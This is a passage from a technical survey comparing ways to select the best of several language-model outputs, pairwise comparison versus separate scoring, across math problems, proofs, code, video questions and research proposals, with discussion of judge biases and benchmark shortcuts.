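The best split also differs between problems in the same set. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies systems that rank solutions with a reward model that uses little compute, then send the best ones to a checker that uses more. Its method starts with a few solutions and checks, and increases both until a solution passes. On HMMT problems that the model could solve, it used 2.9 times less compute than the most efficient fixed split that also solved all of them. With the same compute as the adaptive method, the best fixed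 split succeeded in 74.4% of trials. The checker compared each answer with the known correct answer. A system that relies on GenRM can't stop as safely, because the first solution to pass may be wrong.

Comparison also helps much more on some problems than on others. Singh and colleagues divided LiveCodeBench v6 by difficulty and gave GPT-OSS-20B three pairwise comparisons per candidate. On easy problems, a single sample was already correct 99.3% of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement. On hard problems, comparison raised accuracy from 40.2% to 63.9%. A developer could therefore use most of the comparisons on problems where the first few candidates disagree.

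### What a proper stability test would vary

A proper test would give GenSelect and GenRM the same candidates and the same judge, then change one setting at a time for both. The settings would include the number of candidates, the prompt wording, the sampling temperature, and whether the judge reads summaries or full solutions. The test would also be repeated with several judges and fresh sets of candidates, since a single set may happen to suit one method.

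Some settings apply to only one method. GenSelect's are the group size, the number of repeated runs, and the choice between a knockout and random draws. GenRM's are the number of checks per candidate and the rule that turns scores into an answer. One or two checks would be too few, because Singhi and colleagues usually needed at least 32 for good results. But 32 checks of 64 candidates take 2,048 calls, while eight GenSelect runs take 40. The test should therefore report accuracy at several matched budgets, measured in tokens read, tokens written and seconds on the same hardware.

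The test would also need more problems than the 256 in Comp-Math-24-25. Mahdavi and colleagues warn that results from a single benchmark can be misleading, and small differences are hard to detect on any short test. If two settings disagree on 4% of the problems, it takes about 400 problems for a difference of two percentage points to reach two standard errors, and about 1,600 for a difference of one point.

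## Selecting proofs, where neither method clearly wins

A test with 1,600 problems is practical for short answers because software can grade them, but people have to grade proofs. Four undergraduates spent a total of about 90 hours labeling 864 proofs of 18 competition problems for *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, grading eight proofs for each of 1,600 problems would take over 1,300 hours. Studies of proof selection therefore use small sets of problems, and two such studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether comparing or scoring works better.

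### Why proofs are harder to select

All the candidates claim to prove the same statement, so a selector has no final answers to group or count. If two proofs use unrelated methods, a judge comparing them also has no disputed step to check.

Some proof problems also ask for a final answer, but a correct answer doesn't show that the proof is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants grade over 5,000 proofs by language models. On problems with a final answer, only 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a correct proof. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that the team analysed included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem.

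On the hardest problems, nearly all the candidates may be wrong, and then most of the proofs that even a fairly accurate judge accepts will be wrong. Suppose 2% of the candidates are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Only about 16% of the proofs it accepts are correct.

Mahdavi and colleagues found an extreme case when they tried to automate their grading. They gave GPT-5 48 proofs by GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model, for the last two problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, so its verdicts were right 85% of the time even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither taking the majority of five judgements nor adding a correct solution to the prompt solved the problem.

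### Two studies with opposite results

Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini, another OpenAI model, write eight proofs per problem and then choose among them. They tried scoring each proof with a correct/incorrect label or a grade from 0 to 7. They also tried comparing proofs in pairs, using either a knockout or a Swiss tournament whose results they fed into a Bradley-Terry model.

A single proof was correct 26% of the time. Scoring raised this to 36%, and ranking by comparison raised it to 47%. On the 60 problems for which experts had graded all eight proofs, the tournaments beat both kinds of scoring by about ten points, and the Swiss format was three points ahead of the knockout. Scoring stopped improving after about five candidates, while the tournaments continued to improve. On a larger set of 134 problems, the Swiss tournament gained 17 points over a single proof. (The team had removed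 18 other problems because a bug had made the tournament select the wrong proofs.)

Four months later, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) found that scoring was better. The paper introduced ProofBench, a collection of expert-graded proofs, but tested selection on a separate set of 29 problems. The model o3 wrote 16 proofs for each problem. It also graded each proof five times from 0 to 7, and the median grade was the proof's score.

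Proofs chosen by median grade earned an average of 4.14 points out of 7 from human experts. Choosing the best proof every time would have earned 4.62, and choosing by correct/incorrect labels earned 2.48. Selecting by median grade also worked better than both a knockout and an all-pairs tournament, whatever the number of candidates. With 16 candidates, grading took 80 calls to the model, compared with 15 for the knockout and 120 for the all-pairs tournament.

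| | Dekoninck and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 60, and a larger set of 134 | 29 |
| Proofs per problem | 8, by o4-mini | 16, by o3 |
| Judge | o4-mini | o3 |
| Help for the scoring judge | None | Reference solution and marking scheme |
| Measure of success | Share of chosen proofs that are correct | Average points out of 7 |
| Better method | Comparing | Scoring |

The results may conflict partly because the scoring methods used different numbers of judgements. In the first study, o4-mini seems to have scored each proof only once, since the paper describes the knockout as equally efficient. The median of five grades is less noisy, but it is still a whole number from 0 to 7, so ties among 16 proofs must be common. The mean might have been a better choice, since it ranked proofs more like the experts did when Ma and colleagues tested both on ProofBench (a Kendall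 correlation of 0.578, against 0.540 for the median).

The marking scheme probably mattered more. It lists the steps that earn points on a given problem, and the human experts graded with the same scheme. When the team gave o3 a different marking scheme for the same problems, its grades agreed less with the experts'. A developer who wants a proof of an unsolved problem has neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution. Without them, o3 gave weak proofs 1.7 more points on average and strong proofs 0.8 fewer, which makes the two harder to tell apart. It also selected significantly worse proofs.

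The studies also measured different things. On 15 of the 29 problems, no candidate earned the six points that Mahdavi and colleagues later required for a correct proof. A selector could still raise its average score on those problems by choosing a three-point proof over a zero-point one, but that choice wouldn't help if only correct proofs counted.

In both studies, the model was choosing among its own proofs, which can be harder for it to judge than other models' proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85–88% of proofs by three other models. For o4-mini, the figures were 81.3% and 83–87%. This difficulty affects both comparing and scoring, so it doesn't explain why the results conflict.

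### A rerun with two other judges

In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues repeated both tests with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B as judges. They used the 60 problems with eight proofs each and the 29 problems with 16 proofs each. To compare proofs, they ran an all-pairs tournament. To score them, they had the judge assess each proof 32 times and averaged the results. They stopped at 32 because further judgements brought no improvement. They ran everything with eight random seeds because the results varied so much.

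Which method selected proofs better depended on the judge and the set of problems. Grading proofs from 0 to 7 wasn't consistently better than labeling them correct or incorrect, except when results were measured in average points. The researchers conclude that a 7-point scale helps mainly in finding the best of several incorrect proofs.

They also found no benefit from giving the judges a reference solution or marking scheme, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them. This is hard to reconcile with the results for o3. The value of a marking scheme may depend on the judge, or 29 problems may be too few to measure it.

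Each of the 29 problems in the smaller set is worth 3.4 percentage points. Averaging over eight seeds removes much of the randomness in the judging, but the problems and proofs stay the same. Only 14 of the problems have a correct proof to select. For a method's lead to be significant by McNemar's test, it would have to win on at least six of those 14 and lose on none, which is a lead of 21 points. In the set of 60, six problems are worth ten points, about the lead that Dekoninck and colleagues reported for tournaments.

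The tournaments used fewer calls. Comparing all pairs takes 28 calls for eight proofs and 120 for 16, while judging each proof 32 times takes 256 and 512. Each comparison includes two proofs, but the tournaments still required less than half as much proof text to be processed. A comparison may therefore provide more information than a single judgement. But accuracy rose only slowly after the first 20 or so judgements, so scoring might have done nearly as well with fewer.

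### Shortcuts in proof-judging datasets

Besides being small, a test set can contain superficial cues to which proofs are correct. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for judging the 292 test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. It rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it accepts the proof if it contains three hyphens in a row and rejects it if it doesn't. This rule was right 65% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 (61%).

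The rule works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with three hyphens. A small neural network that saw only a numerical summary of each problem and proof reached 75%, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.

It is unclear how much the keyword rule adds. Mahdavi and colleagues list a baseline of 53%, but Dekoninck and colleagues report that 36% of the test proofs are correct. If so, rejecting every proof would score 64%. With either baseline, a score in the sixties isn't evidence that a judge can follow a proof.

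Labelling errors also limit what the set can measure. Two experts who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. Mahdavi and colleagues treat this as the accuracy of a human grader and conclude that GPT-OSS-120B, at 87.7%, is too close to the ceiling for the set to be useful. That is somewhat too pessimistic. If each expert independently makes an error with probability p, two experts agree with probability

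(1 − p)² + p².

Dekoninck and colleagues set this to 0.904 and get p ≈ 5%. A perfect judge would therefore match about 95% of the labels, about seven points more than GPT-OSS-120B.

A judge trained on such data may learn the data's quirks. In the training experiment described earlier, Qwen3-30B became much better at grading proofs, but the share of accepted short-answer solutions that were correct hardly changed. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with an 8-billion-parameter judge that Dekoninck's team had trained on the Open Proof Corpus. It was right on 82.0% of the corpus's test proofs but only 64.6% of the proofs in a new set. Before that training, the same model scored 71.6% on the new set.

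These shortcuts matter less when a judge selects among proofs than when it judges each one separately. All the candidates for a problem share its topic, and in both selection sets they come from the same model, so neither a topic such as geometry nor the model's usual punctuation helps much in identifying the best proof. A judge that has learned to reward thorough-looking proofs could still choose badly, because proofs by the same model differ in how thorough they look.

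### A knockout first, then repeated scoring

With hundreds of candidates, comparing all pairs takes too many model calls, and so does judging every proof 32 times. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. In their largest setup, a model writes 256 proofs and compares them in pairs, and only the winners advance. After four rounds, 16 proofs are left. The model then judges each one separately 32 times, and the system returns the proof with the highest average score.

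The knockout takes 240 comparisons and the second stage 16 × 32 = 512 judgements, for a total of 752 calls. Writing the proofs takes another 256 calls with any of the methods in the table.

| Method for 256 proofs | Comparisons | Separate judgements | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout until one proof is left | 255 | 0 | 255 |
| Knockout to 16, then 32 judgements each | 240 | 512 | 752 |
| 32 judgements of every proof | 0 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
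| All pairs | 32,640 | 0 | 32,640 |

The combined method takes less than a tenth as many calls as judging every proof, and it replaces the last four rounds of the knockout with a more careful check. If only one proof is correct and it wins each comparison with probability 0.9, it survives four rounds 66% of the time and all eight rounds 43% of the time. The combined method is therefore better than a full knockout if the second stage picks the correct proof from the shortlist more than 66% of the time.

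The first stage can still discard a proof that the second would have selected. Moshkov and colleagues studied this risk while developing NVIDIA's system for the 2026 olympiad. The system repeatedly revises its most promising proofs, and they tested a filter that judged each first-round proof three times and kept the best 32. For each proof that their standard system eventually accepted, they identified the first-round attempt it came from. On 44% of the problems, the filter would have discarded that attempt. They left the filter out of their final system. It used scores, and a rough draft that needs revision is easier to underrate than a finished proof, so a knockout might do better.

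Most tests of the combined method used short-answer problems, which need no human graders. With GPT-OSS-120B, it solved every AIME 2025 problem in all eight runs. It clearly beat majority voting and was at least as accurate as a knockout alone. But these tests can't show how well the method selects proofs, because a judge can compare the candidates' final answers on short-answer problems.

For proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues report only a preliminary test on problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, which they chose because GPT-OSS-120B could barely solve it. The combined method selected a correct proof half the time, while a smaller GenSelect baseline never did. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one problem, and the combined method's larger number of candidates may explain much of the improvement.

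### Proof selection in 2026

NVIDIA's 2026 system scored its finalists separately, and its developers report no tournament for comparison. The system earned 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. Its own judges had estimated about 32, and the entire difference came from problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 also estimated about 32, so models from four developers gave too much credit for the same two proofs.

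Moshkov and colleagues could reduce other errors by combining judges that made different mistakes. They had two versions of their model judge each of 300 proofs eight times, and compared the judgements with the jury's grades. One version accepted eight wrong proofs in all eight of its judgements, but the other version rejected six of those proofs. A rule that required all 16 judgements to be positive accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 positive judgements raised the share of wrong proofs accepted to 17%.

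Such a strict rule is useful for deciding when to stop searching. It doesn't have to harm the final choice, because a rejected proof keeps its average score and can still rank highest. The team also tried ranking proofs by how few judgements gave them a zero, after noticing that the harshest judgement often identified a real gap. This helped early in the search, but after ten rounds each ranking had led to accepted proofs on 44 of 51 problems.

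Asking the same judge different questions can help too. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that smaller models often repeated a proof's faulty reasoning or filled in a missing argument without counting it as an error. One of their prompts makes use of this habit by asking the model to repair the proof, then to reject it if the repair was substantial. They combined 12 judgements from eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight were positive. On ProofBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected.)

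The scoring method in the November 2025 rerun used the same prompt 32 times, so varying the prompt might have improved it. Mahdavi and colleagues varied the judge instead, and found that averaging scores from different models generally failed to beat the best single judge at choosing among eight proofs. Yang and colleagues tested how well a trained 8-billion-parameter judge selected proofs on their 18 problems, with 48 proofs each. It chose better proofs than the model it was trained from, but they compared it only with other judges that score proofs one at a time.

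*FormalRewardBench* (2026) shows that the better format can also depend on the judge, at least for proofs in formal languages that a computer can check. Gödel-Prover-SFT was right 36.4% of the time when it scored proofs separately and 0.8% when it compared them. For RISE-Judge, the figures were 18.9% and 32.0%. A comparison counted as right only if the judge picked the better proof in both orders, and Gödel-Prover-SFT's choices depended heavily on the order. Two independent random guesses would pass this test 25% of the time, so RISE-Judge was only slightly better than chance when it compared proofs, which was its stronger format.

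## When comparison misleads the selector

When Gödel-Prover-SFT compared two proofs, its choice depended largely on their order, which has nothing to do with correctness. Differences in candidates' length, tone and polish can also affect a comparison.

### Confident and wordy answers

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how often a change of style reverses a judge's preference. They used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with competing responses. Four judges, Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, either compared two responses or scored each one from 1 to 7. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judges assessed the pair again. Their preference flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the responses, but only 9% when they scored them separately.

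Larger judges weren't consistently more resistant. In comparisons, the larger Llama model flipped more often than the smaller one (37.8% against 32.8%), while the larger Qwen model flipped less often (32.3% against 38.0%).

A flip isn't always an error, because MT-Bench has no answer key and o3-mini may have improved some responses while rewriting them. A low flip rate also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gave every response the same score would never flip.

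An older study, *The Comparative Trap* by Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), measured accuracy on 1,131 human judgements from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial. In each LLMBar-Adversarial pair, one response follows the user's instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people. The "PREPAIR" columns show results for the study's proposed remedy.

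| Judge | LLMBar, scoring (%) | LLMBar, comparing (%) | LLMBar, PREPAIR (%) | MT-Bench, scoring (%) | MT-Bench, comparing (%) | MT-Bench, PREPAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

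Comparing answers worked better than scoring them separately on the ordinary pairs, but worse on the deceptive ones. Part of its lead on MT-Bench may come from ties between the separate scores, which were whole numbers there. On LLMBar, separate scoring led by 16 points with GPT-3.5 but by less than two points with GPT-4o, a difference of six pairs out of 319.

Jeong and colleagues read a judge's explanations for 100 wrong comparisons and found that in 64 of them it had correctly described the worse response's weaknesses but still chose it. Their method, PREPAIR, therefore has the judge analyse each response in a separate prompt, then read both analyses before choosing. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on LLMBar from 68.0% to 78.1%. When the same model analysed both responses in one prompt, it reached only 68.7%. The original GenSelect prompt also has the model check each solution with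 the others in view, so it may not reduce these errors as much.

### How far this applies to mathematics

Neither study used competition mathematics, where the problem is probably smaller. If two candidates are both correct, it doesn't matter if the selector prefers the more confident one. The candidates usually come from one model, and in GenSelect one model also summarises them all, which should even out their tone and length. A judge can also check a calculation more objectively than it can rate a chatbot's reply.

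Style could still affect the selector's choice when it can't work out the disputed step itself, especially since the original GenSelect prompt includes an instruction to consider clarity and sophistication.

The noise model used earlier can include such a bias. If a wrong solution's style gives it an advantage b, the chance that a comparison picks the correct one is

P = Φ((Δ − b) / τ).

With Δ = τ = 1, this probability falls from 84% without bias to 69% when b = 0.5 and 31% when b = 1.5. A majority vote over repeated comparisons therefore helps when b = 0.5 but hurts when b = 1.5. Separate scores can be biased in the same way, although results from Tripathi and colleagues suggest the bias is usually smaller.

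A direct test would be to rewrite wrong solutions to competition problems in a more assertive style and count how many more of them GenSelect and GenRM then choose.

### What shuffling can repair

Order is easier to deal with than style because software can change it without altering the solutions. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between two research proposals, and reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

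Weak selectors seem to be the most affected by the position of the options. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about long videos, tested the small model Phi-3.5-V on questions with five options. It picked the first option up to 8 percentage points more often than that option was correct. It picked the last option 13.4% of the time, although that option was correct 23.4% of the time. Every stronger selector picked the first option at a rate within 1.4 percentage points of how often it was correct.

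Suppose a judge compares two solutions, one of them correct, and picks the correct one 90% of the time when it is listed first and 40% of the time when it is listed second. If the correct solution is always listed second, a majority vote over nine runs picks it only 27% of the time. If the software shuffles the order before each run, the judge picks correctly in 65% of runs, and the majority vote is correct 83% of the time.

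Shuffling the candidates can't recover information that the judge never used. If a judge always picks the first solution, shuffling makes its choice random, however many times it votes. In the TASTE experiments, models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even with predictions averaged over both orders.

### When every candidate is wrong

A selector that must choose one candidate will be wrong whenever all the candidates are wrong, as they were for 38 of the 256 Comp-Math-24-25 problems in the QwQ-32B experiment. These 38 make up more than half of the 68 problems that GenSelect with eight runs answered incorrectly. If the system could detect these problems and leave them unanswered, 86% of its remaining answers would be correct, up from 73%.

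A pointwise judge can decline to answer by rejecting every candidate, but it has to be very strict. If each wrong solution has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 passes. The acceptance threshold therefore has to rise with the number of candidates.

A developer could also let the selector answer "none", but the selector might rarely choose that option. Tripathi and colleagues had judges compare pairs in which both responses met all the formatting requirements being judged. The judges could declare a tie, but did so for only 2.4% to 7.3% of the pairs. When they scored the responses separately, 84.6% to 93.2% of the pairs received identical scores. A selector trained like the 1.7-billion-parameter model described earlier may be even less likely to reject every candidate, because each group it trained on contained a correct one.

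Another remedy is to have a pointwise judge check the selector's winner. Only one candidate can then pass by mistake. But the selector picks the candidate that looks most convincing, so a wrong winner is more likely to pass the check than a wrong solution picked at random.

### Errors that the selector shares

A second check is less useful if the judge makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the candidates. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such mistakes by adding one false statement to the description of a programming problem, such as a claim that a list is sorted. They did not change the hidden tests that determined whether a program was correct.

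For each problem, a model wrote 64 programs. In the main experiments, a model that saw the same false statement wrote tests, and the selector used the test results to choose a program. A "trap" means that at least one program was correct but the selector chose a wrong one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, first with the original description and then with the false statement.

| Test set | One sample (%) | Selected program (%) | Perfect choice (%) | Traps (%) |
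|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 83.7 → 69.4 | 85.8 → 72.0 | 90.5 → 84.0 | 4.7 → 12.0 |
| MBPP | 70.6 → 58.5 | 74.7 → 68.7 | 78.7 → 78.7 | 4.0 → 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.5 → 66.6 | 86.4 → 80.3 | 91.2 → 88.4 | 4.8 → 8.2 |

On MBPP, the false statement would not have changed a perfect selector's score, but the actual selector's score was 6 points lower with it. The share of traps rose in all 11 combinations of model and test set, by 0.4 to 8.4 points.

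The false statement led the model to write tests that missed the same cases as the programs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of tests that included an input contradicting the statement fell by 18.9 percentage points. When the team removed the statement from only the test-writing prompt and kept the same programs, the number of traps fell, which shows that the tests were partly responsible.

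More tests or programs of the same kind hardly helped. With a 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval+, the selector chose a correct program for 77.0% of the problems. Adding tests raised this to 78.0%, and adding programs lowered it to 76.7%. A separate check of each program's robustness, designed not to depend on the false statement, raised it to 81.8%, and more such checks raised it to 82.4%. The gain from 77.0% to 82.4% is eight problems out of about 150.

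He and colleagues could also predict traps from the pattern of test results, without knowing which programs were correct. Given one problem with a trap and one without, their predictor ranked the problem with the trap as riskier 84.6% of the time. A developer could use this prediction to decide when to run a different kind of check.

These experiments relied mainly on tests, so they don't show that comparing is more vulnerable to shared errors than scoring. A GenRM that misreads a problem will also approve solutions based on the same misreading. Comparison may even help if one candidate avoids the mistake and reaches a different answer. In the experiment with GenSelect and GenRM, QwQ-32B judged its own solutions with both methods, so both had this weakness. Using a different model as the judge should help, but only if it makes different errors. The eight judges in Iyengar's study often made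 the same ones.

### Selecting or solving again

If a selector just solves the problem again and picks the candidate that matches its answer, the developer could skip the candidates and use the selector to solve the problem. The video study tests for this with a measure called the Selection Increment (SI):

SI = accuracy when choosing among candidates − accuracy when answering alone.

For the main test, Qwen3.5-27B answered 1,837 multiple-choice questions about 270 videos, eight times each. A single answer was correct 55.6% of the time and a majority vote 58.9%. At least one of the eight answers was correct for 78.8% of the questions. Other models then received the videos and either chose among the eight answers or answered the questions on their own.

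| Selector | Answering alone (%) | Choosing among candidates (%) | SI (points) | Lead over majority vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5 | 51.8 | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 62.0 | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4 | 61.9 | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Phi-3.5-V benefited most from seeing the candidates but was still much less accurate than voting. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, was more accurate than voting, but mostly because it could answer the questions itself.

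Muse's results on another set, TempCompass, were more extreme. Muse was 1.1 points more accurate when it answered without seeing the candidates than when it chose among them, even though its choices were correct 87.2% of the time, against 79.2% for voting. On a third set, where voting was about 91% accurate, both Muse and GPT-5.6 Sol were less accurate than voting.

The increment can be large because the selector does badly when answering alone. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest increment, 28.7 points, when it selected among its own answers. But it scored only 27.7% when answering alone in that test, about half its accuracy when it wrote the candidates. The setup for answering alone may therefore explain much of the increment.

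Some selectors also picked an option that none of the candidates had given, and one weak selector did so about 13% of the time. The usual scoring counts such a choice as a success if it is correct, even though the selector didn't take it from the candidates. When the researchers counted these choices as errors and corrected for the number of statistical comparisons, the largest lead over voting on the main set was no longer significant.

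The same calculation for GenSelect gives a gain of 12.1 points, since QwQ-32B solved 60.0% of Comp-Math-24-25 with one attempt and 72.1% with one GenSelect run. Solving the problems again can't easily explain this gain, because a majority vote over 64 solutions reached only 68.4%. Reading the candidates must have helped the selector, although part of that help could have come from seeing how many candidates gave each answer.

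The video results may not carry over exactly to mathematics. In the video tasks, the selector gets new evidence by watching the video again, and the question already lists the possible answers. A competition problem with a short answer usually lists no options, so the candidates give the selector more new information.

### A small verifier that beat GenSelect

GenSelect works poorly with selectors that can neither solve a problem nor follow a disagreement between solutions. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which wrote 16 solutions to each problem, summarised them and chose one. The paper compared this method with a much smaller verifier made of a single transformer layer, the basic building block of a language model.

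The verifier uses the internal representations that the DeepSeek model computed for each solution's answer, without reading or writing any text. It processes the answers together, takes into account how many agree, and estimates the probability that each one is correct. The team trained it on 64 solutions to each of 224 problems.

| Test set | GenSelect with the 1.5B model (%) | Small trained verifier (%) |
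|---|---|---|
| MATH | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| AMC12 | 45.5 | 54.0 |
| AIME | 35.6 | 46.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 29.6 | 32.0 |

The verifier solved about 47 more problems than GenSelect on the AIME test, which used 448 problems from 1983 to 2024. It took about 0.006 seconds to judge 16 solutions, while GenSelect took about 130 seconds.

These results are weak evidence about how GenSelect performs with a strong selector. The team trained the verifier for exactly this task, but the DeepSeek model had no training in selection. Such training had made a large difference for Qwen3-1.7B, which is similar in size. QwQ-32B is about 20 times as large as the DeepSeek model. The solutions were also limited to 4,096 tokens. Reasoning models often need more on hard problems, so some summaries probably described unfinished work.

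The verifier uses all the candidates to estimate each probability, so the experiment isn't evidence for scoring solutions in isolation either. On AMC12, with 64 candidates, the verifier reached 58.7%, while the best method that scored each solution separately reached 55.2%. The gap is only about five of the 134 problems, but the verifier also led on the other four sets.

Its scores were also better calibrated than those of the separate scorers. A developer can therefore withhold an answer when even the best candidate is unlikely to be correct, and still benefit from judging the candidates together. The method requires access to the model's internal representations, which companies usually don't provide for closed models.

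### Questions without a checkable answer

Research proposals have no answer key, so human judgment has to serve as the standard. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The team estimated human accuracy by comparing these preferences with the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The two agreed 77% of the time.

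When comparing proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and the other models were within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 reached 58% when it scored each proposal separately, a difference of about two pairs, so comparing brought no clear benefit. More reasoning helped with both methods. At its lowest effort setting, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 48% of the pairs when comparing and 46% when scoring separately.

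In Best-of-N, all the candidates answer the same prompt, but only 18 of the TASTE pairs share a prompt. Fable 5 reached 69% on the other 74 pairs, which suggests that it got only about four of the 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models favoured the proposal that better answered the prompt, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Leaving out the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

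Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

A model may also disagree with the researchers for good reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The schedule supports the first point, since the researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, followed by 60 minutes of discussion.

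Models do much better on research tasks when experiments provide feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments, another program ran them, and the models used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).
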